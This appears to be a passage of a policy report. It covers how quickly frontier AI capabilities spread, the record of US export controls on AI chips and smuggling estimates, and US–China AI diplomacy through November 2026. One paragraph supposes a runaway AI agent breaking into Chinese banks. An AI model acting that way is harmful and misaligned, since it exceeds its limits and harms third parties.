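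The gap on the same index looked much smaller in August, when GLM-5.3 scored 60 and Claude Opus 5 scored 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Artificial Analysis changed its method between the two measurements, so part of the apparent widening comes from the new tests. The estimates for the second half of 2026 are consistent with a lag of roughly four to nine months and show no clear trend.

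### Why catching up gets cheaper

A follower can match last year's frontier model with less computation than the leader used, because training methods improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much less. They used 1,324 results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, C. They then assumed that

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

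where k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the methods. Within families of Meta's Llama models, which share the same methods, k averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

At that sixfold annual rate, a result that took 10^26 operations takes 10^26 ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10^24, two years later. The table compares this rate with the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use and the twentyfold rate that Ho and colleagues got from the Llama 3.1 family alone. The last column shows when the result would take fewer operations than the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24.

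| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time until below 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.6 years |
| 20 times | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1.5 years |

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Across the three Llama families, the plausible range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement. Ho and colleagues also had to assume that methods improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, because they lacked the data to test this assumption.

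Individual models can differ by far more than the average rate suggests. In the data that Epoch AI published with its open-weight estimate, xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, scores 147.4 with about 5 × 10^26 operations of training compute. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 148.2 with about 5.8 × 10^24, or 86 times less. The sixfold rate would predict less than a threefold reduction over those months. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, however, and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently. Distillation can also let a follower train with less compute than it would have needed without the stronger model.

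Better methods help leaders as well as followers. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), distinguish an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given capability, from a performance effect, which lets every developer do more with the same budget. Suppose a leader can run 10^26 operations and a follower 10^25. After a sixfold improvement in efficiency, the follower can match what used to take 6 × 10^25 operations, and the leader what used to take 6 × 10^26. Both can do more than before, but the leader still has ten times as much effective compute.

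The largest developers will usually discover a dangerous capability first, and others will reach it later. Governments could get an early warning by watching those few developers closely, but even if they stopped the leader, better methods would still bring the same capability within reach of others.

### Which leads last

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a company that spends exponentially more on computing every year stays ahead of one that spends a fixed amount, when both benefit from better chips and methods. The answer depends on the measure of capability. If the measure has a maximum, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, the gap eventually shrinks to nothing. If it has no maximum, the gap usually lasts, and closes only if capability grows extremely slowly with compute C, more slowly than log(log C).

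Their model of long tasks shows how one advance can look like both convergence and divergence. Suppose an AI system must get every step of a task right and is equally likely to err at each one. The table shows its success rate on a ten-step task and the longest task it completes at least half the time.

| | Errors per step | Success on ten steps | Longest task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower now | 1% | 90.4% | 69 steps |
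| Leader now | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
| Follower later | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
| Leader later | 0.01% | 99.9% | 6,931 steps |

For the same two systems, the leader's advantage on the ten-step task falls from 8.6 percentage points to 0.9, but its advantage in task length grows from 624 steps to 6,238. The LiveBench scores are like the first measure, which is one reason a 3% gap does not necessarily mean that a follower has nearly caught up.

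Many dangers resemble the measure with a maximum. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through making a weapon, a better model adds little to that danger, and cheaper models eventually reach the same point. Limits on a rival's compute can then delay the danger but cannot prevent it permanently. Military and economic competition may be more like the second measure, because a state may care about how many targets it can attack or whether its system beats the other side's. Chip restrictions could therefore preserve an American advantage over China for many years and still fail to keep a particular hacking technique from criminals.

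These are long-run results. Fogelson and colleagues note that a gap that will eventually close can grow first and could take a long time to close. They also assume that followers benefit from better methods. If leading companies kept more of their methods secret, followers would catch up more slowly.

### Use by firms and workers

People with access to a capable model do not necessarily use it much. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily.

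The two surveys measure different things. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot to improve an email counts as a user in Gallup's survey, even if their employer has not adopted AI. Neither survey shows how much AI changed people's work. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

Firms have to reorganise work, check outputs and connect AI to their own records, which takes time even when the model is cheap. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will spread slowly through the economy. It is weaker evidence about dangerous uses, because a criminal group can use AI for fraud before the average firm adopts it.

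### How licensing slows medicine and driving

Governments can slow the use of AI in medicine and driving through existing licensing rules. On 5 October 2026, a state-approved pilot in Utah began letting an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah was already letting another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

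A better model would not by itself let Nolla skip these stages or prescribe stronger drugs. Regulators in other states can also wait for Utah's results before allowing anything similar.

On 11 November, California used the same kind of power to withdraw permission for Waymo, a sister company of Google, to run its driverless cars on freeways. Several of the cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, as Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reported. It continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

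Licensing can also delay benefits. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that advantage holds on freeways, keeping the cars off them could lead to more deaths, though the regulator was responding to specific failures.

Both cases support Emery-Xu and colleagues' view that national standards are promising for deployment. Licensing works here because Nolla and Waymo operate openly and can lose their permission. It does not restrict a downloaded model on a private computer, and a government is unlikely to apply it to its own army. Two cases also cannot show how much faster AI would have spread without licences, since technical problems and customers' doubts also slow its spread.

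### How long a regime would have

The table shows how long others take to get a capability after it first appears, depending on how they get it. The last two rows use the efficiency rates above. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's original compute matches the leader's original result in ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years, or about 15 months.

| How others get the capability | Time | Main assumptions |
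|---|---|---|
| Download a model that matches a released frontier model | 4–10 months | Developers continue to publish weights; tests reflect real ability |
| Download a model that matches the first system anywhere, for expert work on software flaws | Up to 14 months | Other capabilities may spread faster or slower |
| Run a comparable model on a gaming computer | 6–12 months, perhaps longer | The 2025 pattern continues; a small model is enough |
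| Train one with a tenth of the leader's compute | About 15 months (9–25) | No access to the leader's weights or outputs; efficiency improves 6 times a year (20–3) |
| Train one with a hundredth of the leader's compute | About 31 months (18–50) | The same |

Without an agreement, governments should expect a frontier capability to be widely available within about 4 to 14 months. An agreement that secured model weights and outputs and limited everyone else to between a tenth and a hundredth of the leader's compute might extend that to between nine months and four years. The longer estimates assume that chip controls hold throughout, and AI that speeds up AI research could shorten all of the estimates. A treaty that also slowed research into better methods, as Scher and colleagues propose, could lengthen them.

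Harm may begin some time after a capability arrives. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the gap between release dates from the time people take to switch to a new model and the time they take to deploy attacks or defences with it. A software company that can repair its products in three months could benefit from a four-month lag, but a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years would still be exposed.

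The lag also limits how long one country can slow down alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. At present that would be well under a year. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer.

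## The record of export controls on AI chips

American export controls on AI chips are the closest thing to a working attempt to limit AI's spread across borders. The United States leads them with help from some of the countries that supply the chip industry, but they are not a treaty, and China has not agreed to any limits. Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, but they have got around the controls by using smuggled chips, rented chips, Chinese-made chips and the outputs of American models.

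### How American rules reach foreign factories

American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and the US government claims authority over the ones TSMC makes for them in Taiwan under its foreign direct product rules. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that the rules can cover a product with no American parts if its maker relied directly on American software, technology or essential factory equipment. Advanced chip factories can hardly avoid using at least one of these.

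Controls on chipmaking machines depend more on other governments, because China's main foreign sources of critical machines are the Netherlands and Japan, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. The United States widened its restrictions on these machines in October 2023, apparently to match recent Dutch and Japanese ones, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) notes.

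The long supply chain also helps smugglers. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), points out that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. Each sale is a chance to divert the chip, usually far from American police.

### Four years of changing rules

The controls began in October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says they aim to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. The first version was based on a chip's processing power and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a weaker chip that stayed within the limits.

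In October 2023 the department dropped the data-exchange test and added one for performance density, roughly the processing power per unit of chip area. The department wanted to stop buyers from combining many small chips into something as powerful as a banned one. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), it also required licences for exports to dozens more countries and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

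Nvidia then designed the H20 to meet the new limits. China bought almost $18 billion worth, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before Washington restricted that chip too in April 2025. Washington relented in July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports.

The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which the government never enforced, would have extended the controls to most of the world. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes a middle tier of countries, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, that could each have imported chips equal to roughly 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027.

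In December 2025 President Trump agreed to loosen the controls and let China buy Nvidia's H200, which is more powerful than the H20 but less powerful than the company's newest chips. Under a January 2026 rule, officials review such sales case by case instead of refusing them by default. The government also imposed a 25% tariff on imports of advanced chips not intended for the American supply chain, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

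The United States tightened the controls again on 19 November 2026. Exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, unless the chips are for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The same rule limits how much computing power data centres anywhere may rent to Chinese companies, and it formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Framework. Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* reported that officials had drafted curbs on those two countries by July 2025. Smugglers who used them so had another 16 months before the curbs took effect.

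### Estimating how many chips smugglers moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power but only 3% of the world's. It corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips, because many of them are Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, which each have more computing power than an H100.

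Epoch AI estimated the total number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, then lowered the sum to account for claims that might be false and shipments that might not have arrived, and raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling. The second multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents for the first method and 700,000 for the second.

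The estimated total depends heavily on how much smuggling stays hidden. If 150,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged diversions reached China, the total would be about 190,000 assuming investigators found 80% of the trade, 600,000 assuming they found 25%, and 1.5 million assuming they found 10%. Epoch AI thinks 25% is most likely, partly because investigators detect tax evasion and corporate fraud at similar rates.

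Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged diversions, measured in H100-equivalents. In one, prosecutors accuse three people connected to the American server maker Super Micro. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats anywhere from none to all of the missing 50,000 as possibly diverted. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

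Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used that figure to project a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for its estimate of the Chinese market. An error in that method could therefore affect all three.

Customs records provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. One would expect such a gap if smugglers mislabelled servers leaving Malaysia. But customs offices also differ in how they record goods in transit, and not every server contains a restricted chip.

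### What investigators found

In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. Diario TI (2026) notes that the larger figure covers everything the intermediary bought, not just the servers sent to China. Prosecutors also say that the defendants used replica servers to deceive inspectors. In October 2026, prosecutors charged the owner of another company, Earthmade Computer, with using false papers to send servers to China through places such as Malaysia and Singapore. The charges in both cases remain unproven.

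The American nonprofit C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found Chinese universities buying restricted chips as part of much larger contracts, and shipments that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The amounts were tiny because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named. It also examined the ownership of Megaspeed, which had imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware into Southeast Asia, although Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes all of that hardware as going to China.

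The table keeps the different measures apart. Its rows overlap, so they cannot be added together.

| Evidence | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All smuggling, estimate by Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 | 660,000 | — |
| Alleged diversions counted by Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 157,000 | 282,000 | — |
| Gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records | 2024–25 | — | — | $3.2 billion |
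| Super Micro case, all purchases by the intermediary | 2024–25 | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Super Micro case, servers allegedly sent to China in a few weeks | April–May 2025 | — | — | at least $510 million |
| Earthmade case | 2023–24 | — | — | over $300 million |
| 50 shipments traced by C4ADS | 2023–25 | — | — | $13.4 million |
| University purchases found by C4ADS | July 2025–January 2026 | 56 | — | $1.7 million |

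Diverted chips can go unnoticed for a long time. In late 2025 the Taiwanese company Gigabyte legally sent a rack of 72 Blackwell chips to a customer in Malaysia, with export permits and a signed agreement barring resale to restricted destinations. In November 2026 Gigabyte confirmed from the serial numbers that a rack found in a Shanghai data centre was the same one, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Location tracking on the chips might have revealed the move sooner.

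Transit countries have started to help enforce the controls. Under American pressure, Malaysia has required permits since 2025 to export or tranship advanced American AI chips. In October 2026 its customs officers seized 30 servers, worth about $12 million, that had been declared as electric components, according to AP's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). But in November a Malaysian minister was still asking Nvidia to reveal who its customers in the country were, and the government cannot easily notice chips leaving if it does not know who owns them.

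### Licensed chips that mostly stayed unsold

The US government approved far more chips for sale to China than smugglers are likely to have moved there in the same time. According to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026), the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,868 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell. The approved chips were mainly Nvidia's H200 and AMD's similar MI325X. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but about the same processing power, so the approved chips were equivalent to roughly 880,000 H100s. That is a third more than Epoch AI's median estimate for two years of smuggling.

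But few of these chips reached China. None of the H200s had arrived by May 2026, and a Commerce Department official told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). So smuggling has probably supplied China with much more computing power than these licences have.

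Part of the reason is that Beijing wants to help its own manufacturers, so it discourages purchases of American chips. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the American treasury secretary reports few Chinese orders for the H200 and gives the same explanation. Both governments are therefore limiting the trade, but Beijing is doing so to stop depending on American chips, and that independence would eventually make the American controls useless.

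### Renting chips in other countries

In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models in data centres there and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Fortune (2025) describes.

The 2023 rules prohibited exports of advanced chips "for an entity" based in China, but did not say whether that included renting out chips in a third country. The Commerce Department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover the supply of computing power, so renting seemed to be legal at the time. The department now says that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

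Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power Chinese customers rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Even the low end is about as large as Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute, which excludes rentals.

The November 2026 rule requires a licence if a data centre, or several linked ones, will give Chinese companies access to more processing power than about 750 H100 chips. Exporters must keep records showing that the data centre checks who owns its customers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence, and that the rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media use.

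The limit still allows substantial training. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run typically uses perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to complete 10^24 operations, the most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow. A frontier run of 10^26 operations would take almost 11 years, so the rule should restrict frontier training much more than smaller projects.

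The rule on remote access may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law did not. Chinese companies also tried to book capacity abroad before the rule arrived. Still, Washington can cut off access to rented chips, whose owners are known, more easily than it can recover smuggled ones.

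### Chips made in China

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips of all kinds in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips will supply about 880,000 H100-equivalents, more than the median estimate for all smuggling in 2024 and 2025. But Nvidia will produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and the most powerful Ascend chip has about half the processing power of an H100, which went on sale in 2022.

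Huawei's growth has also depended on foreign parts. Analysts who took apart its best chip of 2025 found processors made by TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects Huawei to finish its stock of foreign parts in 2026. If it then has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as Chinese factories could supply that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

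Export controls also prevent SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, from buying the most advanced lithography machines, and SMIC fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Epoch AI does not expect China to make comparable lithography machines until after 2030. If these forecasts are right, the scarce-input assumption will hold for several more years, because Huawei's progress still depends on memory and machines that few companies make.

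### The distillation dispute

Chip controls do not stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors, but distillation is common in the industry and not in itself illegal.

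Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Neither side has published evidence that would settle how much distillation contributed. A company could use the outputs of American models heavily and still owe most of its progress to its own research. It also needs chips to train the new model and run it for customers, so chip controls still limit how much it can gain from distillation.

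### Whether the controls slowed China

McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Figures on computing power give this argument some support. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. Adding the median estimate for smuggling would raise it to only about 8%. The shortage has also affected DeepSeek, whose use of Huawei chips delayed the training of its next model, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

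The opposing view is that the controls gave China a reason to build a chip industry that will make the controls useless. Huawei's output is growing quickly, and SemiAnalysis describes how Chinese companies have learned to get more from limited hardware. Foreign governments are also becoming interested in Huawei's chips. According to Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026), Malaysia was considering them for its national AI projects in September 2026, attracted by steep discounts.

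Both views can be partly right, because the United States controls chips and chipmaking machines separately. A ban on Nvidia's best chips sends Chinese customers to Huawei, while restrictions on machines keep Huawei from making enough chips to supply them. IFP, a Washington think tank, adds that the Chinese government would steer customers towards Chinese chips even if American ones were freely available. The few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 are consistent with that.

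To choose between the two views, researchers would have to know how many chips Chinese companies would have bought and made without the controls, and which models they would have trained. They cannot infer this from the growth in Huawei's output, because the AI boom would have increased demand for its chips anyway. They also cannot infer it from the lag of several months between Chinese and American models, because nobody knows how long the lag would otherwise have been.

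The overall effect of export controls on China is hard to measure because there is no comparable country without them. The November 2026 rule limiting chip rentals offers a narrower test, because some Chinese developers relied heavily on chips rented abroad while others already trained mainly on hardware at home. If the first group loses ground to the second after the 90-day deadline passes in February 2027, the rental limits are probably slowing it down. If both groups continue at the same pace, the first has either found other chips or needed fewer than US officials thought. The comparison would require records of who rented what, which the cloud companies have not published.

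## What governments and companies have agreed on AI so far

Governments and companies have so far agreed mostly to declarations, dialogues and voluntary commitments on AI. No international agreement limits how capable a model may be or how much computation developers may use to train it. The United States imposed its chip controls on China without China's consent. The two countries started to negotiate about AI in 2026, but both reject a slowdown.

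| Agreement | Whom it covers | What they promise | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | To study AI risks together | Nobody | Nothing |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Not to develop or deploy models whose risks they cannot keep below their own limits | The companies themselves | Bad publicity |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States that ratify it | To keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | A conference of members, which reads their reports | No penalty |
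| UN scientific panel, 2025 | Nobody | Experts report yearly on the evidence | — | — |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | Member states | To cooperate on AI development and rules | Nobody, in the 2025 proposal | No penalty, in the 2025 proposal |
| Call by 22 leaders, September 2026 | Nobody | The leaders urge control of frontier models | — | — |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments | To alert each other to serious AI incidents | Nobody announced | Nothing announced |
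| US–China understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Both governments | To keep a person involved in major military decisions | Nobody announced | Nothing announced |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | To monitor their models and set minimum internal controls | Auditors the companies hire, and committees of their boards | No penalty; the accord is voluntary |

### Declarations and clubs

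At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the United States, China and 26 other countries accepted that the most capable AI could do catastrophic harm, but left each country to decide what to do about it. At the next summit, in Seoul, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, went further and said they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, so it can raise them if it wants to go ahead. The United States refused to sign the statement from the 2025 Paris summit but signed one in New Delhi a year later, which was also voluntary.

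The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it, though a signature alone does not bind a state. China did not sign. The treaty deals mainly with how public authorities use AI. It exempts national security and most research on systems not yet in use, so a government could comply fully without restricting what its companies train. It also has no penalties, like most of the treaties for which Hoffman and colleagues found no measurable effect.

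The UN's panel of 40 scientists has no power over anyone, and the United States voted against appointing its members in February 2026. The panel could still be useful if it narrowed the uncertainty about which capabilities are dangerous, because students in an experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues contributed more after a precise warning. In September 2026, 22 leaders called for control of frontier models, the target that matters most for containment. But according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Trump told the UN General Assembly that same month that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI.

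China and the United States are building separate groups of partners. In July 2026, China launched its World AI Cooperation Organization, which it had proposed a year earlier as a way to share the benefits of AI and coordinate rules. At an AI conference in Shanghai that month, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly poorer ones, according to Asia Times (2026). President Xi's speech there was titled "Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026).

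On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, India and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* lists the signatories, which do not include Taiwan, where TSMC is based, or the Netherlands, where ASML is based. Neither the American group nor the Chinese one is a step towards common limits, because the first wants to keep technology from rivals and the second wants to spread it.

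### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The US and Chinese governments agreed to a formal dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Both were worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

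Xi came to Washington on 24 September. During the visit, the United States and China set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the next exchange would take place by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

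Suppose an American company lost control of an AI agent and it began to break into Chinese banks. The U.S. government would want to tell China quickly that this was not an attack, but it might hesitate to admit a failure and perhaps reveal what the agent could do. Clear rules about what to report would help, but Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. In War on the Rocks' *Triumph or Procrastination?*, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University expects the channel between the two governments to be of little use, because China has difficulty sharing information during a crisis. Even if the channel worked well, it would prevent misunderstandings but not slow AI.

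Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hoped for somewhat more from the dialogue. On 10 November he said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If both governments used similar tests, they could at least agree on what counts as a dangerous result, which Wagman's proposal for agreed brakes requires.

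Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a person involved. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes more general remarks by Xi from the Chinese state news agency. He spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, but did not mention military operations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

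The wording is open to broad interpretation. An officer who has only a few minutes to read and approve a list of a thousand targets drawn up by AI is still "involved". The governments have not defined a "major" operation either. Bessent told CNBC that the competition for AI supremacy would not affect the understanding, The Straits Times reported.

Trump went further the next day and announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", because AI "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. A day earlier, Trump had told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. The two statements are compatible if he objects to rules made by many countries but would accept a deal with Xi alone.

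Domestic politics may have influenced him too. He had just replaced the White House's cyber director because of a string of technology outages, and in the midterm elections, voters from both parties had opposed unlimited data-centre building. The two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What each government refuses to do

Trump has been blunter than Xi about what he rules out. After the September summit, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its AI to China. He put the American lead at a year or more and said some people thought it was two years. Tests of Chinese models in 2026 suggest it is roughly four to nine months. If he were right, American companies could slow down for several months and still be ahead, but he treats the lead as a reason to share nothing.

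China rejects a slowdown but supports regulation. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the American calls for a slowdown by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). A day later he called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control, and for the UN to play the main role. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) adds that China had just published a new version of its AI safety framework. The US and Chinese governments also disagree about where to negotiate, since Trump will not accept a UN mechanism.

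According to Bresnick, China is reluctant because it suspects that American talk of safety is meant to keep it in second place, and because it thinks it can manage the risks of the next few years. A Fortune report, *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), describes the same suspicion.

The September essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei shows why this suspicion is hard to remove. He wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, but also that the United States should keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. A state newspaper called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Amodei wants the restrictions because he thinks a Chinese lead would be dangerous. But a slowdown on those terms would preserve the American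 lead, and in Roussel and colleagues' model, the lagging state needs the most persuading.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the United States and China fear different things. In remarks quoted in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, he says that American companies already use AI to build better AI, which raises the fear that people will lose control of the process. Chinese companies have much less computing power, so they see that loss of control as a long way off. Beijing worries more that someone could use AI to start a mass movement against the Communist Party. If Chan is right, chip controls may delay the moment when China sees a reason to slow down.

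People in both the United States and China suspect that the other country would gain more from restraint on AI. Kat Cammack, a Republican member of Congress, argues that Beijing would be delighted if Washington frightened Americans into slowing down. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, told Global Times in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington seems to want both countries to manage the risks while the United States keeps its technological advantage.

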